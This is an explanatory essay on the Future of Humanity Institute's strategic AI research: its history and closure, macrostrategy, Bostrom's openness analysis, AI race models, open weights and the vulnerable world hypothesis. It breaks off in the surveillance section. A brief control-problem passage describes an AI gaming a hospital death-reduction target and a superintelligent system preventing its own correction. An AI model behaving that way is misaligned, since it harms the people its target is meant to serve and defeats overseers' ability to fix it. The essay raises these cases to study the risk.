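# The Future of Humanity Institute's strategic research on AI: openness, vulnerable worlds and existential risk

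## The Future of Humanity Institute and what it meant by macrostrategy

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and their subjects ranged from engineered pandemics to the ethics of human enhancement. From about 2011, artificial intelligence took up a growing share of their work. They wanted to know how machines more capable than people would affect humanity, and what anyone could do about it beforehand.

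### From a three-year grant to forty staff

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that gift paid for FHI's first three years, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, who stayed to the end and wrote the institute's last publication. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) puts the money from Martin's Oxford school at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 and £1.2 million for the next two years. The reinsurer Amlin added £0.9 million for research on the risks of shared catastrophe models. FHI took on this research partly for the money.

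Money stopped being the main constraint after 2014. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and FHI never managed to spend a large part of it. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff. Besides Bostrom and Sandberg, its best-known researchers included Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, and Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI hired in the early 2010s to work on AI safety.

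FHI turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the subject to a wide public. A Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre followed, in 2015 according to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that funded some of FHI's work, or in 2016 according to Sandberg. In 2017 Allan Dafoe arrived to set up the Governance of AI Program. Sandberg explains that even if someone worked out how to build safe AI, getting companies and states to develop and deploy it safely would remain a separate problem, which the programme was meant to address. The programme grew into FHI's largest team.

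### The closure, as each side told it

FHI belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy, but the two were a poor fit. FHI outgrew the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI staff complained that one small grant took 308 emails to reach their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty's own complaints were mostly petty. Researchers travelled without filing risk assessments, and FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest, forgot to cancel it and left the faculty with the bill.

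In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Senior and junior researchers gradually left, and FHI could rarely replace them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its programme for young scholars, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and faulted his management, including his neglect of relations with the university. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

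The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement attributed its end to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation". An Oxford spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, published by the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team. Oxford gave no specific reason in either statement. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he heard was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

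A 1996 email in which Bostrom, then 23, made a racist claim about intelligence became public in January 2023. He published an apology repudiating the email, but some of his staff thought the apology was insensitive. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure.

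Almost all the evidence that the faculty was hostile to FHI comes from former FHI staff, since the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough. Their account is probably incomplete, because Sandberg himself concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received.

Much of the work had already moved elsewhere. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom's *Media resources and contact information* page lists him in 2026 as founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. By late 2024, Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Armstrong had co-founded an AI safety start-up, and Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) counts Mimir and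 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge among the institutes that FHI helped to inspire.

### Macrostrategy as a way of working

Bostrom called FHI's work macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The term came into use only in the institute's later years, but FHI was already working this way. Researchers first ask how a choice someone faces now would affect the whole future, and only then how it would affect the next decade. They then look for what FHI called crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would radically change the value of the options and might reverse the answer. Sandberg compares finding one to realizing that you have been holding the map upside down.

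The pattern for this kind of argument is a paper on "astronomical waste" that Bostrom published in 2003, two years before FHI existed. It argues that avoiding extinction matters more than expanding quickly. It starts from the utilitarian premise that more well-being is better whenever and wherever it occurs. The reachable universe holds enormous resources that could support happy lives, so every year they go unused is a loss. This seems to favor expanding as fast as possible, but if humanity destroyed itself first, it would lose everything instead of one year's worth.

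A little arithmetic shows how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose a good future would run for $T$ years, up to some fixed end date, with the same value in each year. A delay of $d$ years forfeits a share $d/T$ of that value. Precautions that lower the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$ save, in expectation, a share $\Delta p$. The delay is therefore worth accepting whenever

$$\Delta p > d/T.$$

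If $T$ is a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety justifies a delay of ten million years. Nobody knows $T$ to within a factor of a thousand, but the conclusion survives errors of that size. FHI researchers liked arguments of this form, in which rough estimates are enough to show which option is better because one quantity is far larger than the other.

A later result, the "unilateralist's curse", describes a risk that arises when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories all hold the same dangerous finding, and each independently considers whether publishing it would do more good than harm. One release is enough to make the finding public. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas concluded that actors in this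 position should defer to the group's judgement more than their own reasoning suggests or, better, build institutions through which they can decide together.

An obvious worry about macrostrategy is that it has no natural stopping point. If one overlooked consideration can reverse a conclusion, a researcher who has just changed their mind has some reason to expect to change it again. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand raised a related problem in 2010. When an argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be far larger. FHI was founded on the bet that careful work on such questions could still produce something a decision-maker could use. Sandberg says the institute spent years examining that bet, which seems the right attitude. The works discussed below are a fair test of whether the bet was sound.

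### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow, even if nobody died when it took power. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

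Bostrom opened a talk with the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo exceeded human ability only at Go, whereas superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. The talk's slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, list what he thought remained to be done before general AI arrived.

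One of those tasks is the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. For example, a system rewarded for reducing deaths in a hospital might learn to discharge dying patients so that they die at home, which meets the target without saving anyone. With a weak system, someone notices and fixes the target, but a superintelligent one might be able to prevent the correction.

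Solving the control problem would still leave what Bostrom calls the political problem (the "governance problem" in the slides), which is how to ensure that those who gain power from advanced AI use it for the common good. A junta with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be a political disaster, even though the control problem had been solved. A political failure can also cause a technical one, because a developer in a close race may skip the slow work that control requires.

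A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. Examples would include a democratic or despotic world government with effective authority over every state, or an AI system that no one could oppose. The term is neutral, since a singleton could be good or bad. It could halt an arms race because it would have no rivals, but the outcome would then depend entirely on the quality of that one agency.

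### People alive now, or everyone who might ever live

In the astronomical-waste argument, a happy life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Bostrom calls this the impersonal perspective and contrasts it with a person-affecting perspective, in which only the interests of people who already exist count. The choice of perspective can determine whether it is better to develop AI quickly or to wait.

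Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the person-affecting side. His simplest model gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of further life. Let $x$ be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

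$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

that is, if $x$ is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the medicine. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models allow for waiting while safety research improves the odds. For most settings, the best delay in these models is a few years at most, because people may die while they wait. In the simple model, a person with 40 years of life expectancy has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so someone facing a 10% launch risk gains from waiting a year only if the risk falls below about 7.7%. On the impersonal calculation with a billion-year future, the same wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one part in a billion.

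Extinction is a catastrophe on both calculations, but one includes only the loss of some eight billion lives already under way, while the other also includes all the lives that would have come after. The difference reflects an old dispute over whether it is a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. Defenders of the person-affecting view answer that there is nobody for whom it is a loss. Their opponents point out that burying leaky nuclear waste is wrong even if its victims are not yet born, and ask why a person's date of birth should matter. The waste example does not quite settle the dispute, because those victims will exist and suffer, whereas extinction prevents future people from existing, so one can care about the waste's victims without thinking it a loss that those people never exist.

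*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive. Häggström found this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside because of length, and that an all-things-considered answer would need factors the paper leaves out.

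### Four works and whose they were

Four works contain most of FHI's contribution to the strategic questions about AI, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom uses economic and game-theoretic reasoning to ask whether AI developers should publish their code and ideas. He warns that his verdict on the long-term effects may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or all generations alike. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he uses thought experiments to argue that there may be a level of technology that would almost certainly devastate any civilization that had not first changed how it governs itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, reports the judgements of many AI researchers, surveyed in 2016.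 Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives his own numerical estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe.

None of the four works states an institute position. FHI published the openness paper as a technical report, with a notice on the cover that the views were the author's and not necessarily FHI's. The vulnerable world paper gives Bostrom's views, and *The Precipice* gives Ord's. FHI conducted the survey jointly with Yale University and AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. The survey's forecasts are those of the researchers who answered the questions.

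## What openness in AI development would do, by economic reasoning and a race model

Bostrom's 2016 report *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* asks whether more openness in AI development would be good for the world. When he wrote it, the large AI laboratories already shared much of their work. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their results at conferences, and the companies released some of the code. OpenAI, then a few months old, had named itself for openness. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give the technology to as many people as possible. *Global Policy* published a version of the report in 2017.

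Bostrom uses "openness" to mean the prompt and continuous release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, unless he says otherwise. Openness comes in degrees. A laboratory could be more open than any was in 2016, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its management meetings.

### Near-term gains and the incentive to invent

Software is a non-rival good, so one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Publishing existing code therefore spreads its benefits at almost no cost. Bostrom expects the gain to be small because so much was already public.

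Over several years, openness also affects how much research firms will fund. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that a monopoly on an invention keeps its price high and its use low, but that the prospect of such a monopoly leads firms to fund the next invention. A law that forced developers to share everything would remove this reward, but others would remain. Copying takes time, so an inventor keeps a head start. A mining company that finds a better way to extract its own ore profits even if its rivals copy the technique. Researchers want publications for their careers, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people.

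Bostrom finds no general answer to whether a rule requiring openness would speed AI development up or slow it down. A single developer that shares more than is profitable probably speeds AI development up, since the other firms keep their incentives. But he cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions sometimes displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

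He expects the economic gains from faster progress to outweigh the harms from military uses, surveillance and lost jobs in the near term. This forecast is mostly an extrapolation from earlier technologies, so it depends on near-term AI resembling them.

### Why a closer race weighs most

Bostrom argues that, in the long term, openness affects the control problem and the political problem by speeding up progress, making the race closer and widening outside engagement.

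Faster progress would bring the benefits sooner, which matters a lot on the person-affecting view. It would also leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so extra openness would help them less than it would help people making AI more capable. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent catastrophes from other sources, such as engineered organisms. Bostrom gives all of this little weight, because a little more openness would only slightly change when superintelligence arrives.

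He worries more that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them reach the front and the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to design, build and test the controls for it. A year's lead gives it time to do this, but with a month's lead, the delay may let a less careful rival overtake it. A leader also needs a margin if the safe version of its system performs worse, say by running a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Agreeing to wait becomes harder with more competitors, because one refusal is enough to spoil the agreement.

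The argument depends on some of the control work having to wait until the system exists, which Bostrom presents only as a possibility. If developers could finish all of it beforehand, the leader would have no need to pause.

A closer race has mixed effects on the political problem. One developer is less likely to monopolize the benefits, which Bostrom welcomes, but a singleton is also less likely, and he thinks the world may need one to contain technologies that favor attack over defense. He doubts that many rival AIs would keep one another in check, as some people hope, because competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species, and laboratories that all build on the same open code may all copy the same flaw.

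Openness allows more outsiders to engage with AI development, which counts in its favor. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety lasts longer. Outsiders can correct it. They also have less to gain commercially, so they may put more of their effort into safety.

### Small groups and large ones

Whether openness would really spread power is less clear than Musk's argument suggests. In an endnote, Bostrom gives a deliberately simple model of who finds the ideas that advanced AI needs. Each researcher discovers any given idea at a rate $r$ per year, and a working AI requires $k$ ideas. Within $y$ years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability $p$, and a group of $n$ who pool their work finds it with probability $q$:

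$$p = 1-e^{-ry}, \qquad q = 1-e^{-rny}.$$

Since the AI needs all $k$ ideas, the group's chance of building it is $(q/p)^k$ times the lone researcher's.

If $ry = 0.1$ and the group has ten members, $p$ is about 0.095 and $q$ about 0.632. The group is then about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if the AI needs only one idea. If it needs three, the group is about 293 times as likely to succeed, with a 25% chance against less than 0.1%. The larger group therefore has an overwhelming advantage in a closed world, where each team must find every idea itself. If everyone publishes, the teams share the first two ideas and compete only for the last one, so the advantage falls to about 6.6 times, roughly in line with the group's size.

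Openness could therefore help a small group take control of the future, provided that computing power is plentiful and only a final insight is missing. If computing power is scarce, free algorithms favor whoever can buy the most hardware, which usually means governments and rich companies. Bostrom left open which case would apply. So far it looks like the second. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes the capital needs of leading AI firms as soaring into the hundreds of billions of dollars. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.)

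### Openness about what, and for how long

Bostrom reaches a different verdict for each thing a developer might share.

| What the developer shares | Main effects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code and science | Wider benefits now, a closer race later | Good in the near term, probably harmful in the final stages |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | More people can find and fix dangers | Good, if it reveals little else |
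| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify | Mixed |
| Goals, values and governance | More trust, and more support for projects with widely shared goals | Generally good |

*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an early reply, divides the first row further by separating papers and data from complete code. Complete code is more dangerous to release, because outsiders struggle to rebuild a system from a paper alone. Krakovna suggests that developers publish the code that defines a system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. Publishing the goal code would reveal less about today's language models, because their behavior depends on billions of trained parameters that nobody can read as a statement of goals.

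The timing of openness about code and science also matters. Ideas published long before superintelligence would have spread by then even without publication, so early openness does little harm. A developer could share now and stop as the final stage approaches. However, sharing prevents a monopoly only if it continues to the end. To promise credibly that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, a developer must give up the right to close, but then it cannot protect its lead when it needs to pause. Bostrom does not resolve this dilemma. He adds that if opening later is easier than closing later, a developer that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

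OpenAI's history shows that a policy of openness guarantees little if the company can reverse it. Nothing bound OpenAI to openness, and after GPT-2 in 2019 it stopped releasing its language models for download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that OpenAI announced a new open model in 2025 and then delayed it, citing safety. It released the gpt-oss models that August but kept its most capable systems closed.

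### A model of the race

FHI published a mathematical model of the worry about close races three years before the openness paper. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

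A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cut costs it $\varepsilon/n$, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

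$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at $s=1$ if that fraction exceeds 1. Safety falls as enmity rises and as more teams join.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety $s$ only by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. To the runner-up, winning this way is worth about $s-\Delta$, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving the gap halves the leader's safety level, much as in Bostrom's six-month example.

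With $\mu = 2$, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The direction of each effect is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies. In this model, a smaller $\mu$ always raises the risk. For two bitter rivals who know each other's strength, reducing $\mu$ from 2 to 1 raises it from 42% to 67%. Sharing code would plausibly shrink $\mu$, because teams with the same algorithms differ less in capability.

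### Does knowing more make the race worse?

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

This complicates the case for developers disclosing their capabilities. In the main text of the openness paper, Bostrom expects such disclosure to help society plan and to help governments see when to intervene. But he concedes in an endnote that, in the race model, disclosure would worsen the race and make a solution to the control problem less likely, even if it revealed nothing about how to build AI.

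The model gives weaker grounds against disclosure than the endnote suggests. A company today can test its own systems, so disclosure would mostly move the industry from the table's third column, where each team knows only its own capability, to its fourth, where everyone knows everything. That move raises the risk by nine percentage points at most, and it lowers the risk when enmity and $\mu$ are both low. For two teams with $e=0.5$ and $\mu=0.5$, the risk falls from 78% to 67%. The model also leaves out governments and the public, the groups Bostrom expects disclosure to help.

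A bigger simplification is that the race has a single winner, whose AI determines the outcome for everyone. Up to 2026, several companies have held the lead at different times, and none has gained a lasting monopoly by being first with a capability. This makes gradual development worth analysing too, but it does not refute the model, which concerns a system far more powerful than its rivals.

If the runner-up in a gradual race still gets a good share of the benefits, losing matters less. This lowers $e$ in the model, so developers have less reason to cut corners on safety. However, the model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and a gradual race increases the number of systems that can go wrong. If five developers each deploy a powerful system with an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%.

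### The case for open weights

The openness paper covers code and science but does not discuss model weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. The debate has since centered on weights. Someone who has them can run or modify the finished model without paying for the computing power to train it, as someone with only the code would have to.

The defenders' best argument is about the present concentration of power. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that a few proprietary systems filtering everyone's information are a greater danger than any imagined misuse of open ones. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, quotes him in an overview of the dispute and also lists practical benefits of openness. Academics and small firms can study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and more people can look for flaws. Open models are widely used. Özcan and colleagues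 cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) argues that publishing even a light set of documents with a model's weights would let outsiders audit it.

Defenders of open weights can also answer Bostrom with his own reasoning about races. A rival that downloads a model's weights gets that model but not the training data, methods or hardware needed to build its successor. The leading closed companies are already racing one another, so a ban on open weights would not give any of them six months without competitive pressure.

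This is a good reply to the worry about a close race, but it does not address the objection that users can remove a model's safeguards and that developers cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

### Four months, or ten

Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI safety institute found a similar lag of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public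 tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may better reflect general ability, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

Even an older model can do valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

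Applied to Bostrom's example, these figures suggest that if a closed developer four months ahead paused for six months, open models would reach its old level before the pause ended, assuming they kept up their pace. They might slow down, since followers learn from leaders. Rival closed companies would probably get there even sooner. So there is little of the slack that Bostrom hoped to preserve, but open weights are probably not the main reason.

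Current proposals allow for degrees of openness. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models would remain free to download. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could obtain the weights, through an application process much like the one for UK Biobank's medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might never qualify for open release.

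However, one developer's caution does not bind another. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons such as biological ones, while the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Voluntary tiers do not solve this problem, which resembles the unilateralist's curse. Tiers based on misuse also do not address Bostrom's original concern, because a model can be harmless in itself and still help competitors catch up.

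### Bostrom's later answers

Bostrom returned to the pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after an AGI system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use its help, and to stay fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan for people now alive is therefore to reach AGI quickly and pause only then, before full deployment. A close race makes that pause hard to take. Bostrom warns that a pause could also backfire if work moves to less scrupulous developers, or if hardware keeps improving and AI advances more abruptly when the pause ends.

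Bostrom's 2025 paper on global investment offers another way to make a promise to share the benefits of AGI credible. People and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies developing it, so their claim on the benefits would rest on property law rather than on a publication policy that the company could reverse. The companies could keep their code secret. Share ownership is very unequal, and Bostrom puts its Gini coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92 (1 would mean that one person owned everything). He calculates that a project nationalized by the US government would be more unequal still, at 0.96, because it would exclude about 96% of the world's people.

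Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. Competition usually serves customers better, but he repeats that a leading developer may need room to pause. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host government not to seize the company once it became immensely valuable. To reassure them, he suggests treaties, data centers spread across several countries, and even remote switches that would let a group of foreign states shut down the company's American data centers.

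## The vulnerable world hypothesis, argued by thought experiment

The danger of a close AI race is one case of a broader worry that Bostrom examines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is whether continued invention will eventually produce something that civilization in its present form cannot survive. Bertrand Russell voiced a similar fear about the atomic bomb in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, according to the entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bostrom knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, so he reasons mostly from imagined cases.

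### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, some gray ones and no black one. Bostrom credits luck, not careful policy, for the lack of a black ball.

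Bostrom's main example of luck is the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

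In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard has no good option. He can persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists will try to guess the reason, and some will guess right. Scientists abroad will discover the secret on their own. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might confiscate glass and batteries after a few cities have burned, and enforce the ban with informants and police raids on homes. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger returns when the survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

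The story makes a convincing case that physics, rather than good government, prevented most people from getting nuclear weapons, but it gives no evidence that a real black ball exists.

### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features of today's world:

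- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

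"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Both world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. World GDP fell by at most 15% during the Great Depression.

Some events that meet this definition would not be existential catastrophes, because civilization could recover from them. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when harm would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

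### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | "Safe first strike": a surprise nuclear attack that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do a little damage | "Worse global warming": a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
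| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people set off the disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

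In a Type-2a case, actors can have reason to cause destruction even if none of them wants it. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect some of its nuclear missiles, especially those on hidden submarines, to survive an attack, so neither could strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would then have had reason to attack for fear that the other was about to.

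The history of nuclear testing also shows how a Type-0 accident could happen. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium. During the Second World War, American scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation and not the wartime one. He doubts, though, that igniting the atmosphere would have been a pure accident, because the Manhattan Project's leaders might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1% risk, for fear of a German bomb.

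In an endnote, Bostrom gives a race to superintelligence, like the one Armstrong and colleagues modeled, as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability. He also lists AI among the technologies that could one day make striking first advantageous. A superintelligence that every developer wrongly believed to be safe would fit Type 0 better, since even perfect coordination would not have stopped the launch.

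### Slowing technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world. People could restrict technology, change the motives of those who might misuse it, establish extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help only a little.

Stopping technology altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom counts the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Funders could support the monitoring of disease outbreaks and hesitate to fund work that would make DNA synthesis machines cheaper. Even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, it helps if the defense comes before the weapon. But if the weapon keeps a lasting advantage over any defense,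 this approach only delays the danger.

Changing motives does little against Type-1 dangers, because the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink enormously. Suppose that $R$ people would use a new weapon and that devastation requires at least $N$ of them. Nobody knows $N$ beforehand, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, on which $N$ is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Halving $R$ prevents devastation only if $N$ lies between $R/2$ and $R$. If the scale covers $D$ orders of magnitude and contains that interval, the probability is

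$$\frac{\log_{10} R-\log_{10}(R/2)}{D}=\frac{\log_{10}2}{D}\approx\frac{0.30}{D}.$$

This formula gives 5% for six orders of magnitude and 10% for three, which matches Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by 5% or 10%. Strictly, the formula's results are percentage points, so if devastation was 50% likely to begin with, a five-point cut would remove a tenth of the risk.

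Motives matter more when only a few states have the dangerous capability. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less worrying between countries that get along as well as Finland and Sweden.

### Policing everyone, and governing states

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people who might destroy cities. If 8,000 attackers each killed 150,000 people, they would reach his devastation threshold. If police stopped 99% of them, the remaining 80 would kill 12 million people at that rate, which would be horrific but far below the threshold. If a single attacker could kill billions, however, police would have to stop every one of them.

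This is why Bostrom considers surveillance of everyone. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer reviews the footage and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. The scheme needs AI because without it half of humanity would have to watch the other half.

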